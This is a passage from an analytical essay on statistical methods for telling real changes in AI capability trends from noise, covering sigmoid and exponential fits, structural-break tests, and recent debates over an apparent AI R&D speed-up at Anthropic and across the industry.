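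The 2007 paper adds that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noise makes this worse. Modis tries to correct for this by fitting several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. One forecast made this way, of the number of American Nobel laureates, was still 18% too low ten years later. An S-curve fitted to noisy data before the midpoint is therefore likely to predict a plateau too soon.

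### Plateaus fitted to AI data

In March 2025 METR fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to the time horizons of models released since early 2019, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR saw no sign of a slowdown that would justify a logistic curve. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest because horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period it covered.

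Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached a different conclusion from 15 record-setting models, the latest of them from November 2025. They fitted a single logistic curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons in minutes, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past. They also proposed a model with two components:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

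Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ the release date, $b$ the quality of the base model and $r$ the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for reasoning models. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. When $b$ and $r$ are both sigmoids, the base component passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. Horizons then level off unless a new breakthrough adds another component.

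Ge and colleagues did not present this as a firm forecast, and also considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their theoretical argument concerns a simplified version in which capability is a pure product of sigmoids. The percentage growth rate of such a product can only fall, because each component contributes less and less to it. A falling growth rate is hard to reconcile with a trend that has steepened since 2024. The fitted version avoids this problem because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

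The evidence for the sigmoids is the average squared error, in squared minutes, on the same data used for fitting. It was 27 for the single sigmoid, 204 for the two-component sigmoid model, 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for a two-component model with exponentials in place of sigmoids. This ranking is unreliable because only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error. METR's line minimises errors in log horizons, and the two-component models maximise the probability of the task results. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. The problem is clear from the two-component exponential, which becomes METR's curve when its reasoning term is set to zero and so could not have done worse if both had been fitted to minimise squared error. Squared minutes also give nearly all the weight to the latest models, since a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188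 and a tenfold error on GPT-2's two seconds adds almost nothing.

Even a fair comparison on the fitted data would favour flexible curves, because extra parameters let a curve follow the noise. Suppose an analyst fits $p$ parameters to $n$ points whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the true trend is among the curves on offer. For curves that are linear in their parameters, the expected squared errors are

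$$\text{on the fitted data: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right), \qquad \text{on new data: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

where the new data are fresh measurements at the same dates. With 15 points, going from two parameters to six cuts the first error from $0.87\sigma^2$ to $0.60\sigma^2$ but raises the second from $1.13\sigma^2$ to $1.40\sigma^2$. The curve looks better as it gets worse. For future dates the penalty is usually larger still.

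Newer models can test the single sigmoid's ceiling. That ceiling cannot be far above four and a half hours, because the curve passed its midpoint two months before GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 137 minutes. In December 2025 METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5, which it then put at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the lower end of the interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation prematurely described the sigmoid paper as effectively debunked by models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day it appeared. METR did not publish a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 until 20 February, and the lower end of that interval was 5.3 hours, barely above the ceiling.

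Mythos Preview's result was more decisive evidence against the sigmoid. METR's newer task suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage gives about seven hours, still below the 8.5-hour lower bound of Mythos Preview's interval. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published the same month, used the paper as its leading example of calling a plateau too early. It accepted that exponentials eventually flatten, but disputed that they do so just when someone analyses them.

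The two-component model is harder to refute because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Results from AI models released in the first half of that year therefore could not distinguish the two forecasts. Later time horizons may not distinguish them either, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a test suite that has run out of hard tasks can produce a plateau even if capabilities are still improving. METR's November 2026 update did find that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. *Position*, a later version of the sigmoid paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, says more firmly in its title that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", but it still relies on an inflection point in the past.

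Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and expected the current wave to flatten between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. A count of AI papers gave similar dates. Both series measure activity rather than capability. Both also end before the third wave's estimated midpoint, at about 42% of the wave's ceiling for systems and 35% for papers.

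Jin and colleagues' own parameters show how uncertain the ceiling is. They fitted one curve to the total number of systems and separate curves to systems from academia, from industry and from collaborations between them. Without the starting constants, the three separate curves add up to 768 systems in 2023, almost the same as the 771 from the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to 1,255, while the curve for the total has a ceiling of 1,743.

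Jin and colleagues argued against a singularity partly because the sum of logistics fitted better than an exponential. They compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which, like the BIC, penalises extra parameters. The sum of logistics scored 168.6, and its closest competitor, a formula from research on financial crashes that builds up to a critical date, scored 168.9. This difference is too small to favour a curve with a ceiling over one that heads for a critical date.

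### Epoch's contest of eight curves

Epoch AI ran a better test in April 2026 by scoring curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It compared eight curves on the ECI, log horizons, the mathematics index and WeirdML V2. In the formulas below, $y$ is the score, $t$ is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
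| Single line | $a+bt$ |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ |

Epoch fitted the curves to log horizons, and the names in the table describe their shapes on that scale. A straight line on the log scale means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially, while an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

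Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation, which simulates a forecaster who updates with each new model. It fitted every curve to an initial stretch of data, ending in June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for horizons, and measured how well the curve predicted later data. It then added one observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score, which Epoch chose in advance, was the average error over the following six months. To see whether the ranking depended on a few points, Epoch removed observations one at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data, and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

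The reasoning split scored best on every measure except WeirdML V2, where the single line did. Epoch's broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from three companies and one that interpolated between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Because the upward-curving alternatives scored so close to the reasoning split, Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

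This is stronger evidence than a fit to past data, but it does not test the sigmoid hypothesis, because none of the eight curves flattens towards a ceiling and Epoch did not allow the smooth ones to bend downward. The separate line for reasoning models also relied on hindsight. In cross-validation, Epoch estimated each line without the later scores, but a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to draw that line, because reasoning models did not yet exist.

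Six months is also too short to reveal a distant singularity. After six months, the hyperbola with $B = 0.1$, which reaches infinity in about five years, would be only 5% above an exponential with the same starting level and growth rate. Epoch's result favours faster recent progress over a single straight line on three measures, but it does not show whether growth will keep accelerating.

### A singularity in world output

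World output gives a much longer series on which to test hyperbolic growth, though the best-known early attempt used population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they apparently offered as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 instead of continuing to rise as a hyperbola requires.

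Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put the idea on a firmer statistical footing by adding chance. In simplified form, the growth rate of world output $y$ is

$$\frac{y'}{y} = s\,y^B+\delta+\varepsilon$$

where $\delta$ covers depreciation and other outside influences, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock at every moment. A shock changes the level of output and therefore all later growth, so a lost century can delay everything that follows. Fitted to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gave $B = 0.55$. If that term acted alone, each doubling would take about 68% as long as the last.

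The shocks make the date of divergence very uncertain over long periods. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) simulates 20 histories starting from the world economy of 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data move the median to 2041 or 2060, and applying the same model to population gives 2175.

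The range around 2047 and the model's probability of about $10^{-69}$ that output never diverges both assume that the equation has the right form. The data cast doubt on that assumption. When Roodman forecast each observation using only earlier ones, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and output since 1990 was low relative to them. Growth had not accelerated as the equation requires. With the series cut off in 2000, the median date of divergence was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047.

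## Testing a finished series for a break in trend

Epoch compared its eight curves by how well they forecast. Econometricians more often take a finished series and ask whether and when its slope changed. Their tests compare the fit of one line with the fit of two. The hard part is working out how much better two lines would fit by chance.

### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest such test in 1960. The analyst names a break date before looking at the data, fits one line to the whole series, and then fits separate lines before and after that date. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the statistic as

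$$F(T_1) = \frac{\big(SSE - SSE(T_1)\big)/k}{SSE(T_1)/(n-m)}$$

Here $SSE$ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and $SSE(T_1)$ is the sum with a break at date $T_1$. There are $n$ observations, $m$ parameters in the two-line model, and $k$ parameters that may change at the break. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the noise that remains.

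Suppose that fitting two lines instead of one to 20 points reduces the sum of squared errors from 120 to 80. Each line has an intercept and a slope, so the second line adds 2 parameters and leaves 16 degrees of freedom, and $F$ is (40/2)/(80/16), or 4. If there were no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, $F$ would exceed 3.63 only 5% of the time, so an analyst testing at the 5% level would report a break.

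That 5% holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. They could have chosen the release date of the first reasoning models this way, but nobody had a reason to test April 2024 before seeing a chart that seemed to bend there.

### Searching for the date

If an analyst tests every date for a break and keeps the largest statistic, that statistic will be larger than a typical one even when nothing has changed, because it is the maximum of many noisy numbers. Richard Quandt proposed this maximum as a test statistic in 1960, and Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large it has to be to indicate a break in a wide class of models.

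When one parameter may change on a known date, the 5% critical value is 3.84. In a corrigendum to that paper, Andrews (2003) gives 8.68 for a search for a break date over the middle 70% of the sample and 9.11 for the middle 80%. Analysts exclude dates near the ends because a line can fit two or three points closely by chance. As a result, the test has little power against a recent break, such as the one reported at Anthropic in 2025–26. The corrected values apply only to a single test of a finished series, not to a test repeated at every release.

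Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, used 158 quarters of American output to show how much searching for the break date raises the critical value. The $F$ statistic for a change in intercept and slope had five separate peaks above the conventional critical value of 3.1, between 1950 and 1981. Christiano then generated 1,000 artificial series from a trend with no break. The correct 5% critical value was 5.5 for a date fixed in advance in the middle of the sample, and 10.2 for the date with the largest $F$. The largest $F$ in the real data was 6.14, and a trend with no break would produce a value at least that large a little over 40% of the time.

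Andrews' critical values are also approximations that assume a long series. When Hansen tested a seven-parameter forecasting equation for US GDP on about 200 quarters of data, the standard theory gave a p-value of 0.008, but simulated data gave 0.106. A series of AI records has less than a tenth as many observations.

### More than one break

A test for a single break can miss two breaks that cancel out. If progress speeds up for a year and then returns to its old pace, a trend line with one break captures little of the change. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. It chooses the set of dates that minimises the total squared error, with a minimum length for each segment (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*).

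Trying every combination of break dates becomes slow in long series. Three breaks in 160 quarters allow more than 600,000 combinations, but the series has only 12,880 possible segments. The algorithm computes the error of each segment once and then finds the chain of segments with the lowest total error.

Casini and Perron recommend choosing the number of breaks by first testing the hypothesis of no break against the alternative of any number up to a limit, usually five. If the analyst rejects that hypothesis, they test whether adding one more break significantly improves the fit, and repeat this until it does not. Analysts who start with a test for a single break often stop too early, for example when the first and third segments have the same slope. With 17 AI records the computation is trivial, but requiring three segments of at least four points each leaves little room to vary the break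 dates.

Segmented regression is a simpler alternative in which the two lines must meet:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before date $\tau$ and $b+c$ after it. The analyst tries many values of $\tau$, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and uses the BIC to decide whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify two extra parameters. On short series, the BIC is more lenient than a 5% test. For 17 points spaced like Epoch's ECI records, with independent normal errors, the BIC would find false breaks in up to one in six series that have no break, and the Akaike criterion in up to one in three.

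### How precisely a test can date a break

The usual confidence interval for a break date, developed by Bai, widens with the variance of the noise and narrows with the square of the break's size, so halving the break makes the interval four times as wide. Casini and Perron report that these intervals are too narrow when breaks are small. Intervals from a method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller contain the true date about as often as they should, but can be very wide.

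Hansen computed both intervals for the GDP equation, where the best estimate of the break date was the end of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982. The Elliott–Müller interval ran from the second quarter of 1981 to the end of the data in 2011, so it excluded the best estimate. Hansen's earlier test had found only weak evidence of any break in this equation, which readers can easily miss when they see a precise-looking date.

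Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, build a confidence set for the break date from every date that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject. The same approach works for segmented regression, where the break is where two lines cross. If their slopes differ by 7 points a year, raising one line by 1 point moves the crossing by 52 days.

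### When the noise does not fade

The tests so far assume that errors fade, so that a lucky score in March has no lasting effect on scores a year later. A random walk with drift behaves differently:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

Each period adds a fixed gain $\mu$ and a shock $\varepsilon_t$, and the shock stays in the level for good. Several favourable shocks in a row look just like a steeper slope. If the shocks have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over a year, the average slopes of two adjacent periods lasting $T_1$ and $T_2$ years differ by chance with a standard deviation of

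$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T_1}+\frac{1}{T_2}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 5 points and two years on each side, this comes to 5 points a year. An index with a constant upward drift of 10 points a year will therefore show slopes that differ by more than 5 points a year between the two halves about a third of the time. Measuring the index more often within the same four years doesn't make this less likely. Christiano simulated series from both a random walk and a stable trend, and conventional testing found a break in almost every series of each kind.

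AI progress probably contains some noise of this type. A discovery made early by luck benefits every later model, and even a lucky measurement stays in the frontier series until another model beats it.

Standard tests can also lead to the opposite mistake, as Perron (1989) showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. They mistake stable fluctuations around a broken trend for a random walk, however long the series. Economists had concluded that most of a well-known set of 14 American series were random walks. Once Perron allowed for a drop in level in 1929, he could reject a random walk for 11 of them. He could also reject one for postwar quarterly output after allowing for a lower slope from 1973.

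Perron treated 1929 and 1973 as known break dates, and later work questioned this. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* searched for the break date in the postwar output of seven countries and could no longer reject a random walk in five of them, including the United States.

The analyst therefore needs to know the type of noise to test for a break, and needs to know about any break to identify the type of noise. Perron and Yabu (2005), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, found a way around this:

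1. For a candidate date, fit a trend with a break and estimate $\alpha$, the share of each error that carries over to the next period. A value of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means a random walk.
2. Correct the estimate for its known downward bias. If it lies within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of 1, where $T$ is the number of observations, set it to exactly 1.
3. Subtract $\alpha$ times the previous value from every observation, which removes the persistence, and compute a Wald statistic $W$ for the break. This statistic measures the estimated change against its uncertainty.
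4. Repeat for all candidate dates and take the logarithm of the average of $e^{W/2}$.

Perron and Yabu's test statistic has nearly the same distribution whether the noise fades or accumulates, so one set of critical values works for both. They found the test much more powerful than earlier ones. *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, by Kejriwal and Perron, extends it to several breaks.

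This test is poorly suited to AI data. With 17 observations, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.24, so the procedure would treat any series with $\alpha$ above 0.76 as a random walk. The test also needs evenly spaced data. Release dates could be converted into a monthly series of the best score so far, but that series would stay flat between records, which would add persistence.

### The 2024 break

Epoch AI fitted a segmented regression to 17 ECI records from December 2021 to November 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. It included models from before 2023, which the standard index leaves out. The table compares this fit with a similar one to METR's time horizons and with Epoch's later split by model type. It also shows what happens to two of the ECI results when a few early models are left out.

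| Data | Break | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, 17 records | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| The same without the three earliest | mid-March 2024 | 4 | 16 |
| Time horizon, 15 records | October 2024 | doubling in 200 days | doubling in 139 days |
| ECI by model type | none fitted | 6 (non-reasoning) | 14 (reasoning) |
| The same without GPT-4 | none fitted | 11 (non-reasoning) | 14 (reasoning) |

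The evidence for some break in the 17 ECI records is moderate. Adding a bend to the trend reduces the squared errors by 42% and gives a BIC that is better by 3.4 points. If Epoch had fixed April 2024 in advance, the p-value would be 0.007. Allowing for the search for a break date raises it to about 0.04, assuming independent normal errors. Epoch also resampled the records 2,000 times, and two segments had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. This resampling checks whether the result depends on a few models, but it can't measure the risk of a false alarm, because every sample comes from data that already bend.

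The evidence for a break would be much weaker if the noise were persistent. Treated as a random walk with drift, the same records gain 10 points a year before April 2024 and 17 afterwards, but the difference is only 0.4 standard errors. Much of the apparent volatility comes from Google's GLaM beating DeepMind's Gopher by 5 points five days after Gopher's release. Starting the series with GPT-3.5 raises the difference to 1.3 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of about 2. The random-walk calculation understates the evidence because it treats measurement error as permanent, while the calculation with independent errors overstates it by assuming that deviations from the trend never persist.

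Only six of the 17 records come before the break. The three earliest, from December 2021 and January 2022, have 90% intervals 27 to 33 points wide, more than half the rise of the whole series, but Epoch's fit gives them the same weight as the precisely measured models of 2025. The three early models scored between 104 and 110, and GPT-3.5 reached 118.6 less than two months after the last of them. This steep start raises the slope before the break, so removing the three models makes the acceleration look larger. Without them, the bend removes 85% of the squared error.

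The stronger result depends on only three earlier models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The interval for GPT-3.5's score is 104 to 122. If the break stays at 8 April and the other scores don't change, raising GPT-3.5's score from the bottom of that interval to the top lowers the earlier slope from 10 points a year to 3, while the later slope stays close to 16. The later slope is therefore fairly well measured, and most of the uncertainty about the size of the acceleration comes from the earlier slope. Epoch's intervals are 13 to 18 points a year for the later slope and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one.

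Epoch AI's September 2026 split has a similar weakness. The slope of its non-reasoning line depends heavily on GPT-4, the isolated first record. Without GPT-4, the other nine records rise by 11 points a year, not far below the reasoning models' 14. Keeping GPT-4 but varying its score across its 90% interval gives slopes from 5 to 9 points a year. GPT-4's long time as the record holder is evidence of a slow year, but it is a single observation. The split also cannot date a break, because the two lines overlap from September 2024 to February 2025.

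Time horizons have even fewer early points. Only four of the 15 records come before April 2024: GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of GPT-4, with a gap of almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. An independent analysis of record-setting horizons, which used the BIC to choose between one line and two, put the break in February or March 2024 rather than October. When its author repeatedly removed a random fifth of the points, half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Even this range is too narrow because the samples share most of their points. For a well-behaved estimate, the true spread would be about twice as large.

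A single change in mid-2024 could have produced both the April and October estimates, but so could two separate changes. The dates that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject at the 10% level run from November 2023 to September 2024 for the ECI, and from mid-April 2024 to mid-March 2025 for Epoch's horizon data. These intervals overlap by more than five months. They assume independent errors, so the real intervals are probably wider.

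The date of the break matters mainly for identifying its cause. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, about five months after Epoch's best date for the ECI. The likelihood-ratio interval for all 17 records barely includes that day. Epoch's bootstrap interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends 24 days before the release. Without the three earliest models, the likelihood-ratio interval narrows to late December 2023 through mid-May 2024, which would mean that the acceleration began before reasoning models reached the public. Whether the ECI data are consistent with reasoning models as the cause therefore depends on how much weight to give the three earliest models' scores, which date from the winter of 2021–22 and are very uncertain.

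## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace

The segmented regression that Epoch AI fitted to the 2024 break forces its two lines to meet, so any one-off jump in the data turns up as a steeper slope. Separating the two takes a regression with a term for each:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + J D_i + c\,D_i\,(t_i-\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of a model released at time $t_i$, $a$ and $b$ are the level and slope of the old trend, and $D_i$ is 0 before the break date $\tau$ and 1 afterwards. $J$ is the size of the jump in points, and $c$ is the change in slope in points a year. A pure level shift has $c = 0$, and a pure trend break has $J = 0$. The level and slope can also change together, as Epoch AI's reasoning split allows by estimating both separately for reasoning models.

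Subtract the old trend, and a model released $s$ years after the break has an excess of

$$e = J + cs + \varepsilon$$

With one model after the break, this is a single equation with two unknowns, so any slope change fits perfectly with a suitable jump. A second model determines the slope change, $c = (e_2-e_1)/(s_2-s_1)$, but the fit is again perfect, leaving no residuals from which to estimate the noise. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of $c$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2}/(s_2-s_1)$, even when the old trend is known exactly. With a standard deviation of 2 points and models two months apart, the standard error is 17 points a year, more than Anthropic's entire old slope.

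Waiting reduces the standard error more than adding models does. If the two models are a year apart, it falls to 2.8 points a year. Adding three more models, spaced evenly between them, lowers it only to 2.5.

### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company tracks its progress on the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that release. Anthropic fitted one line to its scores before a break date and another to those after it, then reported the ratio of the two slopes for different break dates.

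| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model, or ten weeks, barely changes the old slope but more than doubles the new one. Much of this follows from the excess equation. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend. If no jump is allowed, the slope must change by 5.8 divided by the time between the break and Mythos Preview. That is 16 points a year if the break came with Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, and 35 if it came with Opus 4.6, 61 days before. Anthropic's fit for the later break gave a larger change still, 52 points a year. All of these figures depend on the score of one model, so none of them measures a lasting pace.

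Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend. If all of Anthropic's models had been improving at 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 5 points above that trend. The shortfall of about 4 points is twice a 2-point error, which is moderate evidence against a general speed-up by that date. Opus 4.7 did not affect Anthropic's slope ratios because it scored below Mythos Preview and therefore did not enter the frontier series.

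A natural explanation is that Mythos belongs to a new, larger class of model, and moving up a class gives a one-off gain. The 5.8 points equal about five months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, which Anthropic estimated with Opus 4.7. Anthropic credited human research for the gain. It had probably used Mythos Preview internally for some time before announcing it, but perhaps not long enough to speed up the development of Opus 4.7.

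Observers also disagreed about whether there had been a jump. In an exchange on Todd's newsletter, one view was that Mythos Preview was on trend, and another that it represented six months of progress in 2.2 months. Both used Anthropic's data, but the first relied on a chart that converted the scores to Epoch's public scale to compare them with models from OpenAI and Google. A model that is well above its developer's trend can still be close to the trend for the industry.

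The next table shows why the question could not be settled in April. It gives the predicted excess over the old trend, in points, under three readings. The first assumes a jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview and no change in slope. The second assumes a slope of 28.8 from Opus 4.5 onward. The third assumes the same jump as the first, plus a slope 63% higher from Mythos Preview onward.

| Reading | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2027 | Apr 2028 |
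|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Slope change only | 2.7 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Jump and smaller slope change | 0 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 25.3 |

In April the three predictions were within a point of each other. By October, the prediction from a jump alone was 5 or 6 points below the other two, a large enough gap to rule it out with scores from a few models. The other two were still less than a point apart.

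### What METR measured

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's progress from August to October 2026. Over eleven weeks they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

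METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. At the lower end, the choice of analysis matters more than the sampling error, so a reader who saw only the 95% interval would be too confident that the speed-up was large. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

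A ratio of slopes does not by itself exclude a jump. Suppose that models arrive evenly over a period of $T$ years and the scores jump by $J$ after a fraction $f$ of it. A least-squares line through the period then gains a spurious slope of

$$\frac{6f(1-f)J}{T}$$

A one-off jump raises the fitted slope most when it falls in the middle of the period, and Mythos Preview came almost exactly halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. Its 5.8-point jump would add 8.7 points a year to the fitted slope. If the old slope was 15.5 points a year, the jump alone, with no lasting acceleration, would make the ratio of new slope to old 1.56, just inside METR's 95% interval.

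The better evidence against a pure jump comes from models released or tested after Mythos Preview. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR's chart also included unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that their scores rule this out. Those scores also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

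These extra models add less information than you might expect from their number. Two of them share dates with released models, and dprkay (2026) treats them in *dprkay's Shortform* as different versions of the same underlying models. If so, their errors are probably correlated. They differ from the released versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The unreleased models at the end of the series are more useful because they lengthen the period over which the excess can grow.

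When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case comparing them understates Anthropic's progress. The ratio alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the redacted evidence could strengthen the case without settling it. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on the AECI chart.

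The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how little precision the data allow. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR derived a value of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A series with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the true value is above or below 2.

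### A jump and a smaller acceleration

dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to put the new model to use, raised the figure to 1.69. Both are below METR's 1.9, as one would expect if a fit without a jump counts part of the jump as slope.

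The timing fits this reading poorly. If Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview caused the faster slope, the effect should appear only after a delay, since researchers have to learn to use the model and then train its successors. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, take three to six months longer to show than improvements to later stages. METR's acceleration starts in October 2025, half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI assistance could explain the acceleration only if earlier models, such as Opus 4.5, were already making a large difference.

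dprkay estimates that the Opus models alone have recently gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates cannot both last, because in April Opus 4.7 was only 4.8 points behind Mythos Preview relative to the old trend, and a difference of 6 to 8 points a year would close that gap in seven to ten months. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic is using Mythos models to train them, a technique called distillation. Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line. A slope estimated from Opus models during the catch-up would exaggerate the lasting acceleration, even though comparing models of the same class seems fairer.

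dprkay's preferred account is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. He also allows that the apparent pattern may be noise. The published points are too few to support three slopes in one year.

### One doubling at each company

Another objection is about which series to test. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024, responded to METR's assessment by separating the ECI records by developer. The roughly twofold speed-up that Epoch AI had found in the industry's best scores in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubles, so each company accelerated once and the frontier's pace did not double twice.

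The frontier's slope is misleading because the frontier is the highest of several companies' lines. Suppose that one company's slope rises from 7 to 14 points a year in 2024, and another's rises from 8 to 16 in 2025. While the first company leads, the frontier rises at 14 points a year, and the second company's acceleration has no effect on it. Once the second company takes the lead, the frontier rises at 16 points a year, only 14% faster than before, although that company's own pace has doubled.

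Revenue is a simpler example of a total that speeds up when its parts do not. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total accelerated because Anthropic's share of it rose.

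nostalgebraist proposes that both breaks have the same cause: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a kind of training that rewards models for solving problems. OpenAI would have adopted it in 2024 and Anthropic about a year later. This would also explain why METR's ratio fell when it included all developers. Their baseline, which begins in March 2024, already contains OpenAI's faster progress, so a comparison with it leaves less of a speed-up to find.

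The proposal is simple, but it depends on when Anthropic began this training at scale. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the break, so the large effect would have to come from a later expansion of the method. Benchmark scores cannot confirm that expansion. The evidence that each company's slope doubled is also weak. nostalgebraist describes the data as sparse and noisy, and splitting a short series by developer leaves even fewer points for each slope.

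### The speed-up and its cause

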